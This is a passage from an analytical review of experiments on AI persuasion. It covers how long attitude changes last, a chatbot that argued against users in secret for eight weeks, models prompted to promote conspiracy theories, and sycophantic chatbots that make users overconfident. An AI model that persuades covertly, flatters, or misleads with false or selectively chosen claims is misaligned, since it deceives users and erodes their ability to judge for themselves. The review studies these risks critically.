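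The size of the effects also suggests that the conversations prompted many people to act without changing their view. In the 2026 experiment, support rose by 0.15 standard deviations and signing by 19.7 percentage points. If the chance of signing rises in a straight line with support, then:

extra signing from the change in support = 0.15 × r × standard deviation of signing

Here r is the correlation between support and signing. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 50 percentage points, so even a perfect correlation would account for only 7.5 of the 19.7 points. A more realistic correlation of 0.4 would account for 3 points. The true figure could be larger if many people had almost enough support to sign, but it would have to be much larger to explain most of the effect.

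People may also sign for reasons other than conviction. The chatbot may have led them through a series of small promises, or they may feel rude refusing after a friendly conversation. The organisation still gains a name and an email address, so the behavioural effect is real even if the signer's opinion hasn't changed. Counting signatures is therefore the right measure for a campaign that wants them, but researchers who want to know what people think still have to ask.

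A researcher might also mistake a favourable attitude for the cause of an action when it is the result. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose products with the help of a chatbot. The share who chose a sponsored product was 26.8% when the chatbot only listed those products first and 55.5% when it actively promoted them, even though they were labelled "Sponsored". People in the groups with active promotion valued their choices at least as much as people in the other groups. The chatbot may have convinced them that the products were good, or they may have come to like what they had already picked. In the petition experiments, people rated their support before they could sign, so signing can't have changed their ratings.

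### Whether certainty predicts who acts

Supporters who signed after the conversation may have become surer of their view, a change the support scale couldn't record. In the exam experiments, attitudes matched voting intentions more closely among students who were surer of their attitudes. But the petition and donation experiments include no reported measure of certainty, and Akbulut and colleagues don't report one either.

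Carrillo and colleagues come closer to testing whether attitude change carries over to action. They had 770 Italians talk to an AI about climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety once a week for four weeks. After each conversation, participants rated their conviction in their initial position and divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a relevant charity. The researchers analysed conviction and giving separately, but they have four pairs of answers from each person, so they could test whether people gave more in the weeks when they felt surer. Because the money was imaginary, that would still only test what people say they would do. The economic experiment on sycophancy used incentivised choices and also measured certainty, but mainly people's certainty about the choice they had just made, so it can't show whether certainty led them to act.

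A better test would measure support and certainty after the conversation and then offer everyone the same petition. Certainty should make supporters more likely to sign and opponents less likely, so its average effect could be zero even if it mattered a great deal. Researchers would therefore need to include the product of the two ratings, each measured from its midpoint:

chance of signing = a + b × support + c × certainty + d × (support × certainty)

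If d is positive, support affects signing more among people who are sure of their view. The researchers should also ask people how important the issue is to them, because in the older research on voting, importance predicted who voted and certainty did not.

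## How long each kind of change lasts, and what happens in ordinary use

A signature stays on a petition even if the signer changes her mind the next morning. Attitudes, certainty and warmth can all fade, so researchers sometimes question participants again weeks later and calculate how much of the change is left:

persistence = later effect / immediate effect

If a chatbot raises support for the carbon tax by 10 points and 4 of them remain a month later, persistence is 40%.

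### What distorts the ratio

Both effects should be differences from a control group, because the control group's views may change too. Suppose support in the chatbot group rises from 50 to 60 and is 56 a month later. In the control group, support stays at 50 on the first day but reaches 54 by the follow-up, perhaps because the tax has been in the news. The effect falls from 10 points to 2, so persistence is 20%. Without the control group, it would appear to be 60%.

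Drop-out can make a lasting change look temporary. Suppose the immediate effect was 10 points among all participants but 6 points among those who later returned. If they keep all 6 points, dividing 6 by 10 gives a persistence of 60%, when for them it was 100%. Researchers can avoid this by calculating both effects from only the people who returned. They still won't know what happened to the others, and if the conversation made people more or less likely to return, the treatment and control groups are no longer comparable.

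People may also remember their earlier answers. Someone who recalls choosing 60 after the conversation may choose 60 again to be consistent, which makes the change look more durable than it is. A control group doesn't remove this problem, because only the people who talked to the chatbot have a shifted answer to remember. Waiting longer before the follow-up helps, as does making it look like an unrelated survey.

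Finally, dividing by a small number magnifies errors. If p is the persistence, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the immediate and later effects, then approximately:

standard error of persistence = √(s₂² + p² × s₁²) / immediate effect

If the immediate effect is 10 points and the later effect is 4, each with a standard error of 1, persistence is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 61%. If the effects are 2 points and 0.8 with the same standard errors, persistence is still 40%, but the interval runs from −66% to 146%.

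### Eighteen weeks after a chat about kidneys

One of the longest follow-ups comes from a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo. Sheen (2025), in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, asked Americans how they felt about a society where people can legally buy and sell kidneys, on a scale from 1 (completely against) to 9 (completely for). Most economists support the idea, but most of the public doesn't. GPT-3.5 then argued for such a society in a chat that lasted about four minutes and let participants reply three times. The control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view.

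Sheen randomly assigned people to chatbots that used one of four styles of argument. The utilitarian chatbot emphasised the lives that a market would save, and the deontological one emphasised people's right to decide about their own bodies. The emotional chatbot appealed to compassion, and the narrative one told a story, such as one about a village woman with kidney failure.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations of people's change scores. The "all styles" column compares the chatbot groups with the control group, while the last four columns compare people's later ratings with their first.

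| Time since the chat | People | All styles | Utilitarian | Deontological | Emotional | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 632 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| 1 week | 499 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 7 weeks | 449 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 18 weeks | 350 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.24 |

The thesis prints 0.13 for all styles at 18 weeks, but its averages and test statistic imply 0.18.

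There is only thin evidence that an argument's style affects how long its effect lasts, as Sheen concludes from reporting that only narrative arguments still worked after seven weeks. The change at that point was significant for narrative arguments (p = .045) and just missed significance for utilitarian ones (p = .08), but the two effects were almost the same size. In a direct comparison, the groups did not differ significantly in how much they had changed (p = .77). By 18 weeks, the utilitarian effect was very slightly larger.

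Sheen also concludes that the chatbots changed attitudes for months, but the change among people who had talked to one was not significantly different from the change in the control group at either seven weeks (p = .20) or 18 weeks (p = .15). Over the 18 weeks, the chatbot group's average rating of kidney markets rose from 3.95 to 4.27 (p = .012), while the control group's hardly moved (from 3.61 to 3.57).

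The persistence ratio shows how little the data can settle. The immediate effect was about 0.62 points on the nine-point scale, with a standard error of 0.14. After 18 weeks, the chatbot groups were up by 0.32 points and the control group was down by 0.04, a difference of 0.36 with a standard error of 0.25. So:

persistence = 0.36 / 0.62 = 58%

standard error = √(0.25² + 0.58² × 0.14²) / 0.62 = 42%

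The 95% confidence interval runs from about −25% to 141%, so all of the effect may have lasted, or none of it. The formula treats the two effects as independent, but allowing for a positive correlation would narrow the interval only a little.

Measured persistence also depends on the unit. In standard deviations, the effect fell from 0.42 to 0.18, so 43% of it persisted, compared with 58% in raw points. People's ratings had drifted apart over the 18 weeks for many reasons, which raised the standard deviation of the changes from about 1.5 points to 2. The same change in points was therefore a smaller effect in standard deviations. Raw points are a better measure of persistence.

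Nearly half of the participants had dropped out by then. Sheen writes that attrition was biased towards people who already favoured kidney markets, and that this made the effects look smaller because such people have less room to move. That follows if supporters were more likely to stay, but if they were more likely to leave, attrition would have made the effects look larger.

A second experiment, with 867 people and GPT-4o, added free trade as a topic. The chatbot explained either why people in the participant's own party favoured the policy or why people in the other party opposed it. Sheen expected views on free trade to be harder to shift, since people would have thought about it more, but found no significant difference between the topics. The only follow-up was one week later, when 678 people answered again.

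In this experiment, the estimate of how much of the change lasted depends on the comparison used. The effect relative to people's own first ratings was 0.27 standard deviations on each topic straight after the chat. A week later it was 0.25 for free trade and 0.23 for kidney markets, so around 90% of the change seems to have lasted. But the control group's ratings had dipped slightly on the first day and then risen by the follow-up. The effect relative to the control group, across the two topics combined, fell from 0.36 to 0.13, so 36% of it lasted, and the later effect was no longer significant (p = .10).

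People who remembered the chat more vividly had changed slightly more (a correlation of 0.12), but the accuracy of their memory was unrelated to how much they changed. Sheen takes this as a sign that vivid memories help persuasion last. Another possible explanation is that people who still agreed with the chatbot a week later found the conversation easier to recall.

### Four weeks of conversations and a question about conviction

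All of these people had a single chat, but ordinary users return to their chatbots repeatedly. In the Talk2AI project, described earlier, Carrillo and colleagues had 770 Italians talk to an AI about the same topic once a week for four weeks. Participants began by writing at least 50 words about their position. During the first three of ten rounds, the website offered them ready-made replies that challenged the AI, such as asking whether it was sure. Carrillo and colleagues found "inertia" in people's conviction from week to week, and interpret this as a sign that people stay anchored to their initial opinions even after repeated exposure to an AI's arguments.

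For the conviction question, people rated the strength of their initial arguments from 1 to 100, which is not quite the same as rating their certainty. After ten rounds with an AI, a woman may be sure that climate change is dangerous but think she argued for it badly. Rucker and colleagues point out that people consider the quality of their evidence when they judge how sure they are, so the two ratings probably rise and fall together to some extent. But people's assessment of their arguments is better understood as one source of certainty than as a measure of it. Asking people how certain they are of their position would have been clearer.

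Participants also gave this rating only after each conversation, so the first rating already includes any effect of the first conversation. If that conversation lowered a participant's conviction from 80 to 70 and the next three changed nothing, all four of her ratings would be 70. This would look like inertia, even though the AI had weakened her conviction and the effect had lasted three weeks. Persistence can't be calculated, because that requires dividing by the immediate effect, which wasn't measured.

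Carrillo and colleagues randomly assigned all 770 people to talk to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3 or a small Mistral model, which allows a fair comparison between the models. Because everyone talked to an AI, the study doesn't show whether people ended up more or less convinced than they would have been otherwise. Stable ratings might also reflect a general tendency to feel sure of things, or a habit of using the same part of the slider.

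Selection is another concern, because 814 of the 2,545 people the panel company invited completed all four conversations, and people who found the AI irritating or unsettling had good reason to stop. Those who reported that the AI had changed their opinion tended to trust AI more, enjoy thinking more, and be more agreeable and extraverted. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that such people are more susceptible to persuasion. That may be right, but agreeable people might also be more willing to tell a researcher that a conversation influenced them.

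### Whether some changes fade faster than others

The experiments in earlier sections give some idea of how long other outcomes last.

| Outcome | Study | Delay | Immediate → later effect | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional shift, UK policies | Hackenburg and colleagues | One month | 8.8 → 3.2 points | 36% |
| Directional shift, candidates | Lin and colleagues | More than a month | | About a third |
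| Certainty (confidence in beliefs) | *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* | Up to 21 days | | Fall persisted |
| Affective polarization | Kim and colleagues | At least four weeks | −5.29 → −1.23 points | 23% |
| Warmth towards the other party | Lira Luttges and colleagues | One week | 9.75 → 1.03 points | 11% |

Partisan feelings seem to fade fastest. After one week, the upper end of the confidence interval for warmth was only about a quarter of the original effect, whereas more than a third of the effect on policy attitudes remained after a month. Chance is therefore not a good explanation for the gap between those two studies. It could explain the gap between policy attitudes and affective polarization, because the interval for affective polarization extends to about 64% of the original effect.

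But the two studies differ in almost everything else. One had British participants, hundreds of policy issues and an AI trying to persuade them, while the other had American Democrats and a friendly chatbot that played a Republican. Some of the initial warmth may also have been politeness.

The result for certainty is even harder to interpret, because a fall in confidence that persists for three weeks may by then be nearly as large as it was at first or only a small fraction of that size.

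Adjusting for the different delays by assuming that effects fade at a constant rate could give misleading results. In the kidney study, 62% of the effect was left after one week. If the effect had kept shrinking by the same proportion every week, less than 4% would have been left after seven weeks, but the estimate was 33%. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out a constant rate. Still, if effects tend to fade quickly at first and slowly afterwards, a one-week figure is a poor guide to what remains after a month.

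Comparing outcomes within one experiment avoids most of these problems. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the one clear effect left after a month was on where people placed their own party, not on how they felt about either party. But since this was the only one of many effects to remain clear, chance probably accounts for part of it. So there is weak evidence that feelings fade faster than opinions or beliefs, and too little evidence to say how long changes in certainty last by comparison.

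### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues in secret

Nearly all of these studies asked people to have a conversation they wouldn't otherwise have had. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) instead let people use a chatbot for their own purposes. He randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The stealth group used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A control group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

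| | Change in attitude | Change on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

A single open conversation moved people about ten times as far as eight weeks of hidden counterargument. If the three groups were equal in size and the first rating predicted the last one fairly well, the standard error for the effect of hidden counterargument would be about 0.03. The true effect could then be anywhere from zero to nearly 0.1, but it is very unlikely to be 0.36.

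Timing may explain part of the gap. If participants rated the policy straight after the overt conversation, the 0.36 is an immediate effect, while some of the stealth chatbot's influence had weeks to wear off. If 40% of the overt effect lasted a month, roughly the share Hackenburg and colleagues found, it would be 0.14, still four times the stealth effect.

How often the topic came up matters more, because the average includes people who never mentioned it:

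average effect = share of people who discussed the topic × effect on those people

The average of 0.034 could arise if hidden arguments worked as well as open ones but only about 9% of people discussed the policy, or if everyone discussed it and the hidden arguments had less than a tenth of the effect of the open conversation. Most people use chatbots for things like recipes, emails and spreadsheets, so an economic policy may well have come up rarely.

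Under either explanation, the chatbot achieved very little that would help someone hoping to manipulate the public. If the arguments failed even when people heard them, there is little to worry about. But if people seldom heard them, a chatbot that steered conversations towards the policy might be considerably more effective, although users would also be more likely to notice the steering.

Evidence from shopping suggests that hiding the intent to persuade weakens persuasion but doesn't eliminate it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 40.7% of people chose a sponsored product when the researchers told the model to hide its intent. That is about halfway between the results for open promotion and for listing the product first, so secrecy roughly halved the effect of promotion. If politics works the same way, secrecy alone can't account for a tenfold gap, and the rarity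 of the topic probably explains much of the rest. However, product choices are much easier to influence than views on economic policy.

Both results in the table concern people's position, so a change in certainty could have gone undetected. After weeks of objections, someone might oppose a policy just as strongly but be less sure that she is right. The rise in certainty seen in the exam experiments is less likely here, because people were not meant to notice the attack.

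The averages could hide a mix in which some people became milder and about as many became more extreme, but a large change in average extremity would have been harder to miss. Because the stealth chatbot always argued against the person's own view, average extremity can't have fallen by more than the average shift. It could have risen while the average shift stayed small if some people became more extreme and others moved far over to the other side. But the yes-or-no question moved by only one point, so very few people could have switched sides.

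### The dispute over real-world influence

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. He doesn't deny that such conversations work, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which he co-wrote, found that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

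Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, draws broader evidence from the November 2026 US midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. When one campaign used a chatbot to text voters, only 1.7% replied. Tadepalli adds that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject drew much engagement from real audiences. He argues that experiments make persuasion easy because participants volunteer their attention.

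The polling argument is the weakest of these. Many things affect an election result, and a four-point polling error would hide a half-point gain from AI advertisements. Polls taken after the advertisements ran would also already include their effect. An advertisement also isn't a conversation, so its failure is weak evidence about chatbots. The reply rate is much better evidence, because it measures whether people reply at all, which researchers assume in experiments.

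Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that the main limit on AI persuasion is getting people's attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. By that estimate, AI offers campaigns a moderate saving on what they already do.

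Researchers on the other side concede much of this. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the election experiments, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that getting people to engage with a chatbot at all is a high bar.

The best reply to the sceptics is that the experiments measure what happens when someone has such a conversation, not how many people would have one. The field experiment supports them on that point, since people who had been using a chatbot for their own purposes moved by 21 percentage points after one open conversation. Polite answers on a slider don't fully explain the effects either, because Hackenburg and colleagues obtained signatures on real petitions.

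Persuasion can also work on people who don't know they are in an experiment. *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* (Gülen, 2025) describes a covert test on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, in which AI-written comments changed more minds than human-written ones. Users go there to have their views challenged, so the AI had their attention from the start. The test therefore fits Kalla's results quite well.

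Most of the disagreement disappears if the quantities are kept apart:

lasting influence = share of people who have the conversation × immediate effect × persistence

If everyone who replied to the campaign with a 1.7% reply rate had a conversation as effective as Kalla's overt one, and 40% of the effect lasted until election day, the average effect across everyone contacted would be 0.017 × 21 × 0.4, or about 0.14 percentage points. That is 140 people in every 100,000 contacted, which could decide a very close race. Even with these generous assumptions, using the 21 points from a survey experiment as a forecast would overstate the campaign's influence by a factor of about 150.

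The same calculation gives a different result for people who choose to ask a chatbot about politics, because nobody has to win their attention. The share of people who do this could also grow. Kalla's stealth effect doesn't show how much these conversations change people's views, because it covers one policy and averages over everyone, including those who never brought that policy up.

His control group also used a chatbot, so the 0.034 does not include any effect of using an unmodified one. It would be the same whether eight weeks with an unmodified chatbot had not changed people's views or had made everyone more certain of them. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need a group that went without a chatbot for eight weeks and a separate question about certainty.

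## Measuring epistemic harm

Epistemic harm is a change that leaves someone's beliefs less accurate, worse calibrated or less responsive to evidence. Measures of shift, extremity and certainty can't reveal it by themselves, because the same change can help one person and harm another. For example, greater certainty after eight weeks with an ordinary chatbot would help someone who had been too hesitant about something true, but harm someone who had become surer of something false.

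The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy for probabilities, makes this concrete:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the probability a person gives to a claim, and the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a chatbot raises a woman's confidence that her country's carbon tax has reduced emissions from 60% to 90%:

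| | Score at 60% | Score at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The tax has reduced emissions | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| The tax has not reduced emissions | 0.36 | 0.81 |

In both rows she moves 30 points and becomes more extreme and more certain, but her accuracy improves by 0.15 in one and worsens by 0.45 in the other.

A single claim can't show whether 90% was too sure, since a careful person will sometimes be wrong. Over many claims, researchers can compare how sure people are with how often they are right. If someone is right 60% of the time and always says she is 60% sure, her average score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If a chatbot makes her 90% sure each time but no more often right, her average rises to 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. In general, for someone who is right a share q of the time and always p sure:

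average Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for poor calibration, which is 0 when p equals q. The second depends only on how often she is right. Extra certainty does no harm if her accuracy rises to match it. If the chatbot also made her right 90% of the time, her score would fall to 0.09.

### Accuracy, calibration and discernment

Accuracy is how close people's beliefs are to the truth, and calibration is how well their confidence matches how often they are right. Discernment is how much more they believe true claims than false ones:

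discernment = average belief in true claims − average belief in false claims

A person can be well calibrated without knowing which claims are true. If half the claims in a survey are true, someone who answers 50% to all of them is perfectly calibrated but has zero discernment.

Studies that ask only about false claims can mistake general suspicion for learning. Suppose that a survey contains equal numbers of true and false claims, and a person gives the same rating to every claim of each kind:

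| | True claims | False claims | Discernment | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 0.16 |
| Believes everything more | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0.20 |
| Doubts everything more | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 0.20 |
| Learns which claims are true | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 0.04 |

Belief in false claims falls from 40% to 20% in both of the last two rows, but accuracy gets worse in one and much better in the other.

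### Surer but no nearer the truth

A chatbot can make people overconfident without telling them anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* explains how, using a model of a Bayesian user who tells a chatbot her hunch. An unbiased chatbot would ignore the hunch and reply with representative examples, so the user would gradually approach the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead picks examples that would be typical if the hunch were right. The user takes them for a fair sample, so each one makes her surer, even if she isn't biased towards her own ideas.

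Batista and Griffiths also prove that the average belief across many such users stays the same. For example, suppose 100 people each think there is a 70% chance that a diet works. If their guesses follow these odds, as the model assumes, 70 of them tell the chatbot that it works and 30 that it doesn't. After enough supportive examples, all of them are almost certain of what they said. The average belief is still 70%, so a study that measured only the average shift would find no effect. But the average Brier score rises from 0.09 to about 0.30 if the diet works, and from 0.49 to about 0.70 if it doesn't.

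The researchers tested the model with 557 people, who tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. The first set was always 2-4-6, and the rule was that all the numbers must be even. People often guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by 2. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, a GPT-5.1 chatbot showed them another set. The researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots that chose these sets in different ways.

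| How the chatbot chose the numbers | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess (such as 2-8-14) | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess (such as 8-10-12) | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about which numbers to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Another chatbot, which praised people's thinking but had no instructions about the numbers, had a discovery rate of 11.8%.

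These figures allow a rough check on calibration. Average confidence fell by 56.8 points in the random-numbers group, so it must have started at 56.8 or higher. Everyone gave their first rating after seeing 2-4-6, so the other groups should have started at a similar level. People who used the chatbot without special instructions were therefore at least about 60% sure on average at the end, but only 5.9% of them were right.

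The evidence that supportive examples prevent discovery is less clear. Discovery rates did not differ significantly between the chatbot whose examples fitted people's guesses and the one whose examples contradicted them (p = .143). Batista and Griffiths call the ordinary chatbot statistically equivalent to the one that fitted people's guesses, but they counted differences of up to 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, which is twice the ordinary chatbot's discovery rate. The advantage of random numbers was much clearer. About 16% of the random-number group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot supported, so some confused people may have left. But even if a sixth of the random-number group left and none of them would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would still be about 25%.

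Random numbers also worked about twice as well as numbers chosen to contradict people. A chatbot that always disagrees selects its evidence according to the user's opinion, just as a flattering one does. Evidence that didn't depend on what people already thought helped them most.

Warning people about flattery may not be enough. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulate a perfectly rational user who can become dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs. This can happen even when the chatbot makes no false claims, or when the user knows it might be sycophantic. Because the result comes from simulations, it shows that the danger is possible but not how often this happens to real users.

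### Persuading people of conspiracy theories

The number game has a known answer, but people have no stake in it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied beliefs that matter more to people. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). An AI then argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false and 2% as true. The table shows the average change in belief.

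| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points even among people it was supposed to convince.

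Measured by directional shift, the GPT-4o model without safeguards was about equally successful at raising and lowering belief. But for someone who starts at 55 on a false theory, a rise of 13.6 points worsens the Brier score from 0.30 to 0.47, while a fall of 12.1 points improves it to 0.18.

The experiments had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic, because earlier studies had found almost no change in such groups. The omission matters little for the claim that AI can push belief in both directions, but it matters more for the claim that AI does so equally well. If belief would have fallen by 2 points without persuasion, the first model's effects would be 15.6 points upwards and 10.1 points downwards.

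Large changes were more common toward the truth. With the same model, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds substantially. Part of the gap probably comes from the scale, because nobody who starts above 60 can rise by 40 points and nobody who starts below 40 can fall by that much. Since the average start was 55, more people probably lacked the room to rise than to fall. Comparing only people who started between 40 and 60 would be fairer, because they could move 40 points either way.

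Trust in AI was a poor guide to whether the AI had helped. On a seven-point scale, it rose by 0.52 after the first model promoted a theory and by 0.37 after it argued against one. People also thought the misleading AI gave stronger arguments and more new information than the AI that argued against a theory, and they rated the two as similarly unbiased. However, when the researchers combined all four experiments and kept only conversations in which the AI had followed its instructions, ratings and trust were higher after it argued against the theories.

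In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people also wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2. When Claude and Grok promoted the theories, the proportion who would share a supportive post rose by less than 9 points, which was not quite significant, and Gemini had no clear effect. People may come to think a theory is plausible without wanting to risk their reputation by sharing it. If real posts follow the same pattern, belief scores would overstate how far a misleading chatbot spreads a theory, and counting posts would understate how many people it had misled.

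The harm was reversible, at least immediately. Researchers told the misled participants that the first model might have lied, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. But a bad actor won't correct the false claims, and this result doesn't show how long the false belief would have lasted without a correction.

Checking whether the AI's claims are true would also miss some of the harm. Telling GPT-4o to argue accurately cut the share of false claims made in support of the theories from 22.8% with the standard model to 5.9%. With this instruction, GPT-4o didn't try to promote the theory in about 15% of conversations, and belief fell in those. When it did try, its effect on belief was still 64% as large as without the instruction. As in the number game, it could mislead people with true examples, by mentioning suspicious facts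 and leaving out their context.

### Political knowledge and trust in institutions

*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) studied people using chatbots to research political topics, a more common use than asking to be convinced of conspiracy theories. In the study, 1,147 people in the UK researched two of four topics, such as immigration and climate change, with either a chatbot or a search engine. Before and afterwards, they rated their agreement with eight true and eight false statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

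This design measures discernment, the gap between agreement with true statements and agreement with false ones. Among chatbot users, agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points and agreement with false ones fell by 0.18, so the gap grew by 0.31. Among search engine users, it grew by 0.18. But the main statistical analysis, which also took account of the topics people hadn't researched, found no reliable difference between chatbot and search engine users.

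Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots and search engines work equally well. They had decided to treat differences between −0.05 and 0.05 on their model's scale as negligible, but the interval for the actual difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13, which is too wide to show equivalence. Research itself had an effect of 0.26 on the same scale, so chatbots could be up to about a third worse than search engines or up to about 50% better. The study is still decent evidence that chatbots don't greatly increase belief in misinformation, because chatbot users became more accurate.

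The study also reports no difference in "extremism", but it measures this by how often people crossed 3.5 on the scale, which is closer to counting people who changed sides. Someone who moves from 5 to 7 isn't counted, so the study doesn't show whether chatbots make people more extreme.

In follow-up experiments with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to be sycophantic or persuasive made no clear difference to average belief in true and false statements. Either version could still have changed many people's beliefs without much effect on these averages. The persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so it would push some people towards the truth and others away from it. The sycophantic version supported whatever people already thought, which would strengthen both correct and incorrect beliefs.

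The researchers also asked about trust in institutions, experts, the media and technology, and found no clear effect of doing research with either tool. Trust is harder to interpret than belief in a false statement, because more trust is an improvement only if it is deserved.

An experiment run before the 2024 US election shows why trust and factual belief need separate questions. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) gave 5,432 registered voters an AI-written article or a chat with GPT-4o. The article or chat either explained what was wrong with rumours about non-citizens voting or dead people on the voter rolls, or covered a different subject, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read real published articles that made the rumoured claims.

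| Effect on a 0–10 scale | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the rumours | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 (not significant) |

The warning had no significant effect on people's confidence that their own ballot, or ballots in their county, would be counted properly. This makes sense because the rumours concerned other places. A single question about trust in elections would not have shown this.

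All of the original effect on trust may have remained, since the 95% confidence interval for the later effect runs from about −0.06 to 0.21. The results therefore don't show that the effect on rumours outlasted the effect on trust. The election result caused much larger changes in trust. After their candidate won, Republicans' confidence in the count shifted by about a point relative to other voters'. The counting itself hadn't changed, so much of what this question measures has little to do with how well officials count votes.

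People also became less inclined to believe other rumours on the topic, which their article or chatbot hadn't covered, by 0.48 points. Linegar and colleagues see this as broader resistance to misinformation, but it might also be suspicion of any report of a problem with an election. To distinguish the two, the researchers would have needed to check whether people still believed true reports of problems.

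### When there is no agreed truth

Researchers can test the factual beliefs behind the view that a carbon tax is fair, such as whether poorer households pay a larger share of their income in the tax, but they can't calculate a Brier score for the view itself. People who agree on the facts may still disagree about fairness, so to find out whether a chatbot has harmed them, researchers need measures that don't depend on which side they take.

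Researchers can test whether people know the best arguments against their own view by asking them to write these arguments down and having people who hold the opposing view grade them. Asking people whether they understand the other side is a weaker test, because a pleasant conversation can make them feel better informed than they are. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) measures changes in political knowledge separately from changes in people's confidence in their own understanding. Knowledge is only part of what matters, since someone can recite her opponents' arguments perfectly without ever considering that they might be right.

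Openness to counterevidence addresses that problem, but researchers shouldn't measure it simply as willingness to change one's mind. Someone who gives in to every argument is no more responsive to reasons than someone who never moves. It would be better to give people a strong and a weak argument against their view and compare the effects:

responsiveness = shift after the strong argument − shift after the weak argument

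A gullible person who moves 10 points both times scores 0, as does a stubborn person who never moves. Deciding which arguments are strong is difficult, though people on opposite sides can often agree that an argument is irrelevant or badly supported. People may lose this kind of openness while their attitudes stay the same. In the exam experiments, for example, new arguments did not move students once they believed they had resisted a strong message.

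Researchers could also test whether people know that something is influencing them by asking what the chatbot was trying to do and comparing the answers with its instructions. Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues would have done badly on this test, because they considered the flattering chatbots unbiased. Asking people whether their view has changed is less useful, since they often don't notice, as in the experiments by Jordan and colleagues with brief texts and reworded questions. People also forget where they learned most of what they know, so a lack of awareness is normal and doesn't show that anyone has misled them.

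All of these tests examine the person. The remaining option is to examine the AI's methods and ask whether it persuaded people honestly.

### Judging the outcome or the method

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits their biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to undermine their ability to decide for themselves. The same conversation can contain both, as when a fitness coach cites good medical evidence and also shames a client about her body.

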